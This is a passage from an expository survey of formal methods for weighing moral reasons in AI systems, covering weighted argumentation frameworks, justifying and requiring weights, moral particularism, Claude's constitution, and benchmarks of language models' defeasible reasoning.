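| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The smoker's privacy yields an argument against disclosure. The partner's autonomy yields one in favour, because the information would help the partner make better-informed choices. The partner's concern for privacy falls below the threshold, so it produces no argument. The smoker's concern for autonomy reaches the threshold but also produces no argument, because the rule about autonomy covers only the person who would receive the information. The smoker's privacy, at 3, outweighs the partner's autonomy, at 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, that consent would have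 undercut the argument from privacy, and the assistant would have told the partner.

Weights of this kind can handle the thrown eggs. Suppose the client's privacy has a weight of 3, while the neighbour's safety has a weight of 5 when the client threatens violence and 2 when he threatens to throw eggs at her car. The counsellor should then warn her about the violence but not about the eggs, without anyone having to write an exception. However, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend entering all factual claims as axioms, which no argument can attack, so before the calculation began, somebody would have to find out whether there was a play.

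The framework never adds reasons together. Suppose the smoker lives in an apartment block and smokes on the stairs, and 200 residents each have a reason of weight 2 to want to know. The smoker's reason of weight 3 defeats each of theirs individually, so the assistant stays silent, and it would do the same for 200,000 residents. A defender can reply that adding reasons has bad results too, because with enough mildly curious neighbours it would justify revealing somebody's most painful medical secret.

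That reply works only when each of the many has little at stake. Suppose an assistant can prevent a serious injury either to one person or to five others, and every reason has a weight of 5. The one person's argument ties with each of the other five arguments, so the grounded extension contains no recommendation. A principle under which their number makes no difference would be hard to justify to the five. A rule could let numbers break ties without letting them outweigh a stronger individual claim, but Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not include one.

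The framework doesn't even add up the reasons of a single person. If the partner also had a reason of weight 2 about second-hand smoke, the smoker's reason of weight 3 would still outweigh each of the partner's reasons, although both burdens fall on the same person. Contractualism doesn't obviously require this, since it objects to adding up the claims of different people. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave arguments that contain several moral reasons to future work.

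Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also admit that people could manipulate their weights to control which arguments win. A partner who reports 4 for autonomy instead of 2 learns the secret, and a smoker who expects this will report 5 for privacy. They expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights or the system would infer them from context. People could then no longer win just by reporting a bigger number, but the designer would in effect decide how much the smoker's privacy matters.

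Honest reports would not be enough either, because one person's 3 may not mean the same as another's. The condition that reasons be generic, meaning that anyone in the smoker's position could give them, suggests a remedy. Arguably, a reason's weight should also be the weight it would have for anyone in that position, rather than the number this smoker reports. Exaggerating would then achieve nothing. But somebody would still have to decide how much weight a typical secret smoker's privacy should get, and the smoker might reasonably reject the answer. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have only an informal link between the weights and reasonable rejection. We can conclude from comparing 3 with 2 that the smoker's objection is stronger, but not that the partner's objection is unreasonable.

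### Can an audience be wrong?

A program can prove that, for an audience that puts trust first, the counsellor should stay silent. The proof does not show that trust should come first, because the same program would give an equally valid proof for an audience that ranked the client's reputation above the neighbour's life.

Objective acceptability does not close this gap, because it still depends on which values the encoder lists. An argument is objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ordering of those values, and Bench-Capon assumes from the start that everyone involved accepts them as worth promoting. No audience can rank a value first if the encoder left it out, and some audiences will rank a worthless value above everything except fact if the encoder included it.

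A ranking can be learned from experts. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after elderly people and has duties such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy. Its designers gave a learning program pairs of actions for which ethicists had agreed how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and which action was preferable. The program then searched for a principle made up of alternative sets of minimums. Each set contains, for every duty, a minimum difference between two actions in how far they satisfy or violate that duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one set.

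The resulting principle reproduces every verdict in the training cases and, unlike a fixed ranking, it can weigh duties differently from case to case. But the robot may apply it to new cases that the ethicists would have decided differently. The ethicists' agreement on the training cases is some evidence that those verdicts are right, but people with similar professional training may make the same mistakes.

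People could also defend their rankings by argument. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes that language models and people reason together about values, to explore a question rather than to win a debate. The model would rely on *argument schemes*, which are common patterns of reasoning, and on *critical questions*, which can defeat an argument that follows a scheme. One scheme has the form "in these circumstances, this action will achieve this goal and so promote this value". Its sixteen critical questions include whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action also sets back another value.

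In one of their invented conversations, a user proposes making abortion illegal because all humans have a right to life. The model asks about a woman's right to choose, and the user answers that the right to life takes precedence. In Bench-Capon's framework, this answer would identify the user's audience, and the program could compute her verdict. In this conversation, the model instead asks her why, which suspends her proposal until she gives an argument for the ranking. If she also supported the death penalty, the model could point out the contradiction, and she might decide that people who kill forfeit the right to life. If neither side can defend its ranking further, the conversation can turn to evidence about the consequences of a ban.

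Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose this as a research programme and do not test whether such conversations improve anyone's values. Questions can reveal that a person's ranking is inconsistent or that she has no reason for it. They may not settle a dispute between two people who can each defend a consistent ranking. The model also has to choose which rankings to question. If it asks "why?" when one user puts the right to life first, but not when another puts the right to choose first, the first user may change her mind only because she was questioned.

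## How can moral reasons be weighed when their force depends on the case?

A ranking of values determines which argument wins, but a moral reason can still matter when it is outweighed. If the counsellor warns her client's neighbour, she does the right thing but breaks a promise. Dung's semantics labels the argument from the promise "out", the same label it gives an argument that rested on a mistake. Some philosophers who object to treating the two cases alike have helped build formalisms that give reasons weights.

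### What an outweighed reason leaves behind

Alcaraz and colleagues cite the philosophers Errol Lord and Barry Maguire on the "sin" of confusing weight with defeasibility. The counsellor may warn the neighbour if the threat outweighs her promise to the client, or if the client undercuts the promise by releasing her from it. She owes the client an explanation or an apology only in the first case, and philosophers call what she still owes a *moral residue*.

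Formal argumentation can capture part of this difference. ASPIC+ records whether an attack is a rebuttal or an undercutter, so a program could check which kind defeated the argument from the promise, and add a duty to explain only if it was a rebuttal.

*Accrual*, the way reasons combine when each would lose alone, is harder to capture. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) gives the example of Max, who is invited to a distant relative's wedding at a bad time of year. The inconvenience outweighs the prospect of seeing either his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone, but not the prospect of seeing both. If the argument from inconvenience defeats the argument for seeing each aunt separately, Max stays at home, which is the wrong result.

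Some philosophers deny that outweighed reasons survive. John McDowell thought that a virtuous person isn't even tempted by a third doughnut when eating it would be gluttonous, because the requirement to refrain *silences* the reason for eating it. If so, the label "out" would be accurate after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* finds this odd when the reasons are closely balanced, because the reasons to eat would cease to exist even if the reasons to refrain were only slightly stronger. Silencing also fits broken promises badly, since a counsellor who had no qualms about breaking one would seem callous.

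### Weighing a piece of cake

Alcaraz and colleagues start from a pair of scales, with reasons for an act in one pan and reasons against it in the other. Each reason has a *default weight*, which other facts can change without being reasons themselves. An *undercutter* reduces the weight to zero, an *attenuator* lowers it and an *amplifier* raises it.

In their example, a man's mother has given him a piece of cake and made him promise to eat it. He is on a video call with her, and his hungry niece is sitting next to him. He can only eat the cake or give it to his niece, and either of them would enjoy it. But the niece stole a toy from another child earlier in the day, and it would be unfair to reward her. He then learns that she sincerely regrets the theft, and his mother, seeing how hungry the girl looks, releases him from the promise.

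| Reason | Direction | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised to eat the cake | For eating | 2 | 0 (his mother's release undercuts it) |
| He would enjoy it | For eating | 2 | 2 |
| His niece is hungry | For giving | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | For giving | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Against giving | 3 | 1 (her regret attenuates it by 2) |

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, and required if it is the only permissible one. On the default weights, eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so he must eat it. On the final weights, eating scores 2 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so he must give it away. With only one of the new facts, the totals tie (at 2 with the release, at 4 with the regret), so he may eat the cake or give it away.

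Alcaraz and colleagues define four ways to calculate a final weight. Two of them are:

- *Additive*: u × max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators)
- *Mixed*: u × default weight × (1 + amplifiers) / (1 + attenuators)

Here "amplifiers" means the sum of the amplifiers' final weights, and likewise for "attenuators". The value of u is 0 if any undercutter has a positive final weight and 1 otherwise. The program starts with the considerations that nothing else affects and works up to the reasons, so the graph must not contain cycles.

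All four functions reduce the theft's weight to 1, but in other cases the choice of function can change the verdict. Suppose the counsellor's promise has a weight of 3 and the threat a weight of 5. The client says his message was a line from a play, and the counsellor half believes him, so she treats his excuse as an attenuator with a weight of 1. The additive function lowers the threat's weight to 5 − 1 = 4, which still outweighs the promise, so she should warn the neighbour. The other three functions lower it to 5 / 2 = 2.5, so the promise outweighs the threat and she should stay silent.

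Treating the same excuse as an undercutter would be worse, because an undercutter with any positive weight takes full effect. An excuse with a weight of 0.1 would remove the threat as completely as one with a weight of 3. The model does allow reinstatement, since the threat would return at its full weight of 5 if the theatre's denial undercut the excuse.

The final weights also record whether a losing reason was outweighed or cancelled, and moral residue depends on that difference. The promise keeps its weight of 3 when the threat outweighs it, but has no weight once the client releases the counsellor. A positive weight on the losing side isn't sufficient for a residue, though. The man who gives away the cake forgoes a pleasure with a weight of 2, but he owes nobody an apology. To identify residues, somebody would also have to mark which reasons concern something owed to another person.

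### Learning the weights from decided cases

The weights in the cake example are stipulations. To obtain better ones, Alcaraz and colleagues propose that experts describe which considerations bear on which options and decide a number of cases, after which a genetic algorithm looks for weights that reproduce the decisions. It works as follows:

1. Create ten candidate solutions, each a complete list of weights between 0 and 5. All weights start at 2.5.
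2. Score each candidate by the number of decided cases in which its weights yield the right permissible options.
3. Keep the better candidates, and replace 40% of the population by splicing pairs of lists together.
4. Change one randomly chosen weight in each new list to a random value.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

They tested this on artificial data. A program generated a large random graph with hidden weights and used it to decide 500 cases with five options each. The algorithm trained on 200 of the cases and predicted the other 300. Its predictions were about 90% accurate when the large graph had 50 considerations, and well above 80% when it had 100.

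Which function the algorithm used made little difference, even when a different one had generated the data. Accuracy was between 90% and 96% in all sixteen combinations. Changing the function did change the verdict in the counsellor's case, but there the weights stayed fixed, whereas the algorithm can compensate for a different function by finding different weights. A learned weight therefore shouldn't be read as a measurement of how much promises matter. Under the additive function, doubling every weight in a graph changes no verdict, so decided cases can determine at most the ratios between weights.

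In another test, Alcaraz and colleagues gave 40% of the training cases random answers, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. They conclude that the method is fit for real data, which will contain mistakes. However, random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones because they don't shift the weights in any one direction. If a panel of ethicists always gave too little weight to people's privacy, its decisions would be consistent, and the algorithm would learn the error.

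The last experiment gave every consideration the same weight of 2.5 instead of learning the weights. Accuracy was still 62% to 73%, depending on the function, so learned weights improved it by roughly 22 to 28 percentage points. Much of the moral information is therefore in the structure of the graph, which the algorithm doesn't learn. A person has to decide, for example, that a mother's release undercuts a promise and that a niece's regret only attenuates a theft.

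All of these cases came from a model of the same form as the one the algorithm was fitting. The experiments show that 200 verdicts are enough to predict most others if moral verdicts come from adding up weights in a known graph. They didn't test whether human verdicts have that form, and philosophers have raised several doubts about whether moral reasons can be added this way.

### When do reasons add up?

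Adding weights solves Max's problem. If the inconvenience has a weight of 3 and seeing each aunt has a weight of 2, the inconvenience outweighs seeing one aunt but not seeing both. A priority ordering ranks reasons but gives no way to add them. Nair and Horty consider introducing a further reason, the prospect of seeing both aunts, with a higher priority than the inconvenience. But it would be implausible to treat this reason as unrelated to the two separate ones, and they knew of no successful account of how to derive its priority from the priorities of those two.

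Two reasons for the same conclusion, though, aren't always stronger together. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat more bearable. In Nair and Horty's medical example, two symptoms each suggest a disease that a certain drug treats, but together they suggest a third disease for which the drug is inappropriate. The graph of Alcaraz and colleagues can represent this if the encoder knows about the third disease, since each symptom can be both a reason for giving the drug and an undercutter of the reason that the other symptom provides.

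Reasons can also overlap, which is a subtler problem. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain is a reason not to do it, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding the two would count the same pain twice. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends a restricted form of addition, in which fundamental reasons that don't overlap add up once all the conditions and modifiers are fixed. Heat and rain aren't fundamental reasons against going for a run, because they matter only by affecting how miserable it would be.

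Even the cake example may break this restriction. The niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her enjoyment a weight of 2, but hungry children enjoy cake partly because they are hungry. If her enjoyment adds no weight beyond that of her hunger, the final total for giving falls from 4 to 2 and ties with the total for eating, so the man would be free to eat the cake himself. Anyone who checks a weighted graph therefore has to ask whether two of its entries are really one, because the calculation can't detect this.

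The contractualist framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues avoids double counting by never adding reasons together, so it can't conclude that Max should go to the wedding. Whether double counting or failing to add reasons is the worse error depends on the case, but a critic can at least point to overlapping reasons in the list.

### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

Suppose that a passer-by can save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. Most people think that the rescue would be admirable but not required, so both rescuing the child and standing by are permissible. In the model of Alcaraz and colleagues, two options are both permissible only if their totals are exactly equal. If the child is also holding a small dog, the reasons for the rescue become slightly stronger and the totals are no longer equal, so the model wrongly implies that the passer-by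 must run into the fire.

The philosopher Chris Tucker, following Josh Gert, gives each reason two weights. Its *justifying weight* is how strongly it pushes an option towards being permissible, and its *requiring weight* is how strongly it pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible. Avoiding severe burns justifies a great deal, but it requires nothing, because people may sacrifice themselves if they wish. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, put Tucker's theory into formal terms. An option is permissible compared with one alternative if

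total justifying weight of the option ≥ total requiring weight of the alternative,

and it is permissible overall if it passes this comparison with every alternative.

A puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm illustrates this. A passer-by has promised to meet a friend at a café and has three options: go to the café, save a child and suffer burns, or stand and watch.

| Comparison | Justifying and requiring weights | Result |
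|---|---|---|
| Café and standing by | Café 25 and 25; standing by 0 and 0 | Standing by is impermissible, because 0 < 25 |
| Café and rescue | Café 525 and 25; rescue 100 and 100 | Both are permissible, because 525 ≥ 100 and 100 ≥ 25 |
| Rescue and standing by | Rescue 100 and 100; standing by 500 and 0 | Both are permissible, because 100 ≥ 0 and 500 ≥ 100 |

The café and the rescue each pass both of their comparisons. Standing by passes against the rescue but fails against the café, so it is impermissible overall. A promise worth 25 can rule out standing by when a child's life, worth 100, cannot, because a reason's weight can depend on the alternative. Compared with the rescue, standing by spares the passer-by the burns, which is worth 500. Compared with going to the café, it spares nothing, since both options avoid the burns. Going to the café has a justifying weight of 525 against the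 rescue because it both avoids the burns and keeps the promise.

The second kind of weight is needed even when weights depend on the alternative. If each reason had only one weight, avoiding the burns (500) would outweigh saving the child's life (100), and the rescue would be forbidden.

Varying the numbers tests the theory. If the burns would be slight, with a justifying weight of 50, standing by has 50 and going to the café has 75. Both are less than the rescue's requiring weight of 100, so the passer-by must save the child. If the burns have a weight of 80, standing by still fails, but going to the café reaches 105 and is permitted. The promise to have coffee then determines whether the passer-by must save the child or may walk away. A defender could say that something trivial always makes the difference in a close case, but many people would deny that a promise to have coffee counts at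 all against saving a child.

In the counsellor's case, the American Counseling Association's draft code gives the threat justifying weight, because the code lifts confidentiality without requiring a warning. The *Tarasoff* duty to protect gives the threat requiring weight as well. Suppose the promise has a justifying weight of 3 and a requiring weight of 3, and the threat has a justifying weight of 5. If the threat's requiring weight is 0, the counsellor may warn the neighbour or stay silent. If it is 5, she must warn, because the promise's justifying weight of 3 is too low to permit silence.

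Yu and colleagues build an argumentation framework from these comparisons by treating each option as an argument. One option attacks another if the second fails its comparison with the first. In the café case, the only attack is by the café option on standing by, so the two options that nothing attacks are permissible. If two duties each require more than the other can justify, the options attack each other and neither is permissible. The graph therefore distinguishes a choice between two acceptable acts, where neither attacks the other, from a real dilemma, where each attacks the other. The counsellor's mutual attack under preferred semantics doesn't separate the two cases.

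An option that loses to any alternative stays impermissible, even if that alternative is itself impermissible, so options are never reinstated. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule agrees with the grounded extension when all the reasons are of one type (for instance, all with more justifying than requiring weight) and neither the reasons for an option nor their weights vary with the alternative. Under these conditions, anything that attacks an option's attacker also attacks the option, so the grounded extension doesn't reinstate any options either. The café case doesn't meet these conditions, although the two methods happen to agree on it.

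A machine often has to pick one act from several permissible ones. Yu and colleagues prefer the option with the larger margin, which is its justifying weight minus the other option's requiring weight. In their example, a judge must award custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Both awards are permissible, but the father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

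A machine that followed the same rule in the fire case would make a disturbing recommendation, to go to the café rather than attempt the rescue. The café's margin over the rescue is 525 − 100 = 425, while the rescue's margin over the café is 100 − 25 = 75. The margin measures how safely permissible an act is, not how good it is. Avoiding the burns adds 500 to the café's margin and leaves the rescue's unchanged, so the more a heroic act would harm the person doing it, the further its margin falls below the alternative's. The philosopher Daniel Muñoz instead ranks permissible acts by requiring weight, which puts the rescue (100) above the café (25). His ranking also favours the father, by 3 to 2, so the custody example could not have revealed the difference between the two rankings.

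Yu and colleagues leave amplifiers, attenuators and similar modifiers to future work, while Alcaraz and colleagues give each reason only one weight. Each model would need more numbers to cover the other's cases, and somebody would have to supply or estimate them.

### Can a list of exceptions be complete?

Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more. Jonathan Dancy denies this. A promise extracted by force may give no reason to keep it. A person's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. *Holism* is the view that a feature can gain, lose or reverse its force as a reason from one case to another.

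Dancy goes on to *particularism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes its boldest form as the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version holds that there may be some, but that good moral judgement does not depend on them. This threatens formal systems. If any feature can count for an action in one context and against it in another, and no finite set of principles determines when this happens, then every graph or set of rules will eventually give the wrong answer.

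Horty replied in his 2007 paper *Reasons as Defaults* that default logic produces holism from a fixed set of general rules. The client's message is a reason to believe there is a danger, but if he is rehearsing a play, another rule excludes that reason. The message then has no force, although the rules are the same. Holism therefore doesn't imply that there are no principles. *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (2011) strengthens the point with contrary-to-duty obligations, which also follow from rules but apply only after somebody has broken another duty.

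In the graph of Alcaraz and colleagues, a modifier can reduce a reason's force to zero but can't turn it into a reason against. To handle a reversal, an encoder can instead let the cruelty of a pleasure undercut the reason for promoting it, and enter a separate reason against helping. Some holists think this describes the example better anyway, and deny that the pleasure itself becomes a reason against helping.

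Horty's reply removes one argument for particularism but doesn't show that a finite set of rules is enough. Two older problems suggest that it may not be. One is the *qualification problem*. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that one can cross a river in a rowing boat only if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, the boat doesn't leak, and so on with no obvious end. Non-monotonic logics deal with this by assuming that the boat works until there is evidence that it doesn't.

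The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar difficulty with words, which he called *open texture*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Looking up "vehicle" doesn't help. The lawmakers wanted a quiet park and never considered whether children's pleasure was worth some noise, so that question is still open when someone brings a toy car.

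Defaults help less with open texture and with Dancy's examples than with boats. Someone who wrongly assumes that a boat is sound will find out when it leaks, and a court can correct someone who misreads "vehicle". But a machine that overlooks a morally relevant feature may never find out, because nothing guarantees that an event or authority will correct it.

Defenders of formal methods can answer that a framework only has to be extendable, not complete. Alcaraz and colleagues assume that finitely many considerations determine the verdict in any one case, and a particularist can accept that. When someone discovers a new exception, they add a node and an arrow and leave everything else as it was. This is an advantage over a strict rule, which would have to be rewritten each time.

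The reply has two weaknesses. The framework is extended only after it makes a mistake, as when one with no entry for severity recommends a warning about thrown eggs. The freedom to extend can also leave a framework with no real constraints, since an encoder can add an undercutter to reverse any verdict they dislike. As a safeguard, Horty's work on precedent suggests requiring each new distinction to be consistent with earlier decisions and to bind later ones. A particularist would still say that a person's judgement found the exception and the framework only recorded it, but that record is very useful to anyone who wants to check the judgement.

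### Explanations and firm rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic faced the same choice when it revised the document describing how its Claude models should behave. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Nolan, 2026). The January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model must understand the reasons behind its instructions to generalise to new situations, and that people can apply specific rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Askell and colleagues hope Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct for itself any rule they might have written.

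This is close to the holism that Horty formalised, except that nobody lists the exceptions. It is not particularism, because Anthropic still wants Claude to apply broad principles. Knowing why a rule exists can help someone work out exceptions that a list omits. A counsellor who knows only that she must keep confidences cannot tell whether the rule still applies when a client consents to disclosure. If she knows that the rule protects the client's trust, she can work out that consent undercuts the rule. But she can also use that purpose to talk herself into bad exceptions, for instance by reasoning that this client would trust her more in the long run if she told his family everything.

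The hard constraints rule out exceptions in the cases where a bad one would do the most harm. But even a firm rule has to be interpreted. The constraint against serious help with weapons of mass casualties forbids weighing the help against its benefits, yet somebody still has to judge whether a particular answer about chemistry counts as serious help.

Anthropic also values firm rules for making a model predictable, but Dancy would question whether predictability needs them. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of his 2004 book, *Ethics without Principles*, compares two well-behaved people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Patty's friends can rely on her if they have known her for years and share most of her moral views. A developer who tests a new model has neither advantage. The developer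 can test whether the model follows a rule like one of Gerry's by knowing only what the rule forbids and whether the model did it, but testing judgement like Patty's requires a view about the right answer in every case. When the model changes its verdict because a detail has changed, somebody must also decide whether that detail should have mattered.

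## How accurately do language models compute defeasible conclusions?

If a problem states all its rules and priorities, a program can compute the right answer. Researchers can therefore measure a language model's accuracy without taking a moral view themselves. Such problems need no moral content, but a model that fails them is unlikely to work out what the counsellor's rules imply.

In an early test, Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou gave GPT-4o small theories in defeasible logic (*Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2024). The model made mistakes when two rules conflicted and neither had priority, apparently because it did not allow for the possibility that a statement and its opposite could both be unprovable.

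### A benchmark with an argumentation engine

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test based on ASPIC+. A program generates theories and questions about them, then scores the answers with an argumentation engine. A second, independently written engine gave every claim the same status as the first. The fixed test set has 1,440 problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In six tasks the model analyses a theory, for instance by working out which claims stand. In the other six it has to change a theory to reach a required result, for instance by adding rules that defeat a particular claim. Each problem specifies whether to compare arguments by their last link or their weakest link.

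The claims have meaningless names, so general knowledge is no help. One of the easier problems contains these lines, among others:

- ko9 ⇒ ls2
- gn5 ⇒ ¬ls2
- ls2 ⇒ ik2
- mk7 ⇒ lq8
- lq8 ⇒ dv8
- Priority: ¬mk7 > mk7

The model must label six claims as justified, overruled or undecided, which correspond to the argumentation labels "in", "out" and "undecided". The premise mk7 is overruled because its opposite has priority, and dv8 is overruled because it depends on mk7. One rule supports ls2 and another supports its opposite, but neither prevails, so ls2 is undecided, as is ik2, which depends on it. Other lines of the theory justify the remaining two claims.

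In a harder task, *defeat diagnosis*, the model receives a claim that is not justified and must find where its support fails. For each point of failure, the model must name the attacker and say whether it rebuts, undercuts or undermines. If something attacks the attacker without success, the model must also say what saves the attacker.

### Where the best model fails

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the results leave out some of the strongest systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, fully solving 82.4% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting and 61.5% at its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 39.3%.

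Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems but only 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. Its results on the six analysis tasks show where most of that gap comes from.

| Task | All problems | Last link | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an English description into a theory | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Decide which claims are accepted under various semantics | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Predict which claims an update will change | 86.7% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
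| List the support for a justified claim | 85.8% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| Label claims under grounded semantics | 61.7% | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| Diagnose why a claim fails | 57.5% | 100% | 15.0% |

The 57.5% for diagnosis is therefore the average of a perfect score and a very poor one. Comparing weakest links takes more work, but that is probably not the whole explanation for the poor score, because more reasoning did not help. The model solved 18.3% of the weakest-link diagnosis problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 15.0% at both higher ones.

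Such a consistent failure looks more like a misunderstood definition than random errors. The example prompts that Deveci and colleagues print name the ordering, such as "weakest-link elitist", but don't define it, so a model that had learned a slightly different definition would get the same kind of problem wrong every time. This is a guess, and nobody has tested whether adding the definition to the prompt would help.

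Weakest-link problems are harder for some models but not all. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.3% of the weakest-link diagnosis problems and 28.3% of the last-link ones. Because the two groups contain different theories, Deveci and colleagues tested the effect of the principle itself by posing some identical theories under both principles to a small model they had trained. That model solved more problems under last link than under weakest link in both sets, 55.0% versus 30.0% in one and 41.7% versus 23.3% in the other, so the principle itself affected its accuracy.

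### Mostly right answers

A model can label nearly every claim in a problem correctly and still fail the problem. On the grounded labelling task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but solved 35.8% of the problems completely. Its partial score fell from 95.1 on the five simplest levels of the test to 84.5 on the five most complex, while the share of problems it solved completely fell from 72.5% to 10.0%.

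Part of this gap arises because errors compound across claims. If a model labels each of ten claims correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Deveci and colleagues made this calculation for 20 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) at three levels of complexity. In 45 of the 47 combinations of configuration and complexity where the model solved any problem, it solved more than the calculation predicted, so mistakes cluster in certain theories.

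Longer derivations reduced accuracy in 19 of the 20 configurations, and 16 configurations were less accurate on undecided claims. Asking about more claims at once did not reduce accuracy in any configuration. Of the 11,671 failed answers on the analysis tasks, 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement, and only six were correct answers in the wrong layout.

The partial score may matter more to someone who wants a single verdict, since mistakes about other claims do no harm. But it may overstate a model's accuracy on the claims that matter most in a case like the counsellor's, because a verdict usually comes at the end of a long derivation, and a conflict between two duties leaves a claim undecided when neither has priority.

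### Does formal practice transfer?

Deveci and colleagues also used their engine's scores as rewards to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. For each new problem, the model produced 16 answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. After 200 steps, the model solved 53.3% of held-out problems, up from 20.4%. On levels more complex than any it had trained on, it improved from 6.2% to 38.4%, so its gains were not limited to the kinds of problem it had practised.

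Most of the gain was in changing theories, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% in analysing them. This kind of training also depends on the model occasionally finding a right answer. On one type of weakest-link problem, the engine rewarded only one of 2,480 answers during training, and the trained model still solved no problems of that type.

Deveci and colleagues then tested the model on five older benchmarks of defeasible reasoning. They also ran twelve configurations of untrained open models on samples from the same benchmarks.

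| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Range for untrained models | Qwen3.5-4B before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Resolve contradictions by ranking the sources | 73.2–96.5% | 92.8%, 93.9% |
| LogicNMR | Apply explicit default rules as information arrives | 34.7–98.9% | 94.1%, 95.5% |
| δ-NLI | Say whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an everyday inference | 76.2–90.3% | 82.4%, 84.4% |
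| DEFREASING | Decide whether a property passes down from a category | 69.9–83.0% | 70.0%, 70.2% |
| Belief-R | Keep or revise an earlier conclusion after new evidence | 48.2–50.6 | 49.9, 49.6 |

The Belief-R score averages a model's accuracy on cases where it should keep its conclusion and cases where it should revise it, so a model that never revises can score 50. Qwen3.5-4B came close to never revising, with 97.3% accuracy on the first kind of case and 2.4% on the second. After training, its accuracy on the second kind was 1.6%. Eleven of the twelve untrained configurations revised correctly in fewer than 6% of the cases that required it.

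The small model already handled updates well in LogicNMR, where the default rules are explicit. In δ-NLI, it could also usually tell that a piece of evidence weakens an everyday inference. But it almost never withdrew its own conclusions in ordinary language, even after practice with formal theories. Reasoning with formal theories and withdrawing conclusions in ordinary language may be largely separate skills. If so, a high score on ArgGYM would be weak evidence that a model revises its conclusions properly in conversation.

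Deveci and colleagues trained only one small model, once, and the training helped much less with analysis than with changing theories. A score near zero can mean that models understand a question differently from the people who wrote it. For example, models that read Belief-R's rules as having no exceptions would have a consistent reason to keep their conclusions. DEFREASING shows a similar pattern, with Qwen3.5-4B scoring 5.4% on one of its five categories and at least 92.9% on each of the others.

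### Noticing a defeater but keeping the conclusion

Belief-R alone cannot show whether a model overlooks the defeating evidence or notices it and keeps the conclusion anyway. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) test for both in *DERELAB*. Their program generates conversations about invented things such as "Kitylu", adds one fact at a time, and computes the right answer after each addition. In the conversations about default rules, they ask the model whether a hypothesis now holds, and then whether the latest fact strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

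Sadhu and colleagues class GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, as a standard rather than a reasoning model. It answered correctly about 97% of the time when new evidence supported its existing conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the evidence defeated that conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified the evidence as weakening the hypothesis in 95.4% of such cases, but revised its answer in only 20.3%.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and extended reasoning can nearly remove it. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting evidence than on defeating evidence. With thinking on, the difference was less than one point. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a 67-point gap too. On simpler problems, about properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, GPT-5-mini had almost no gap.

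The order of the questions also affects accuracy. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the evidence before the main question instead of after it, the rate at which Gemma-4-31B recognised weakening evidence fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. A model's correct description of a defeater may therefore depend on having just answered the main question, which would make it less useful as an independent check.

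### Results on newer models

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tests more recent GPT and Claude models on a benchmark of theories in defeasible logic, built from a database of biological knowledge. The model has to supply a missing fact, a missing rule or an exception to a rule, and a program then recomputes what follows. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 problems with each of two prompt styles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all of them with one style and 133 with the other.

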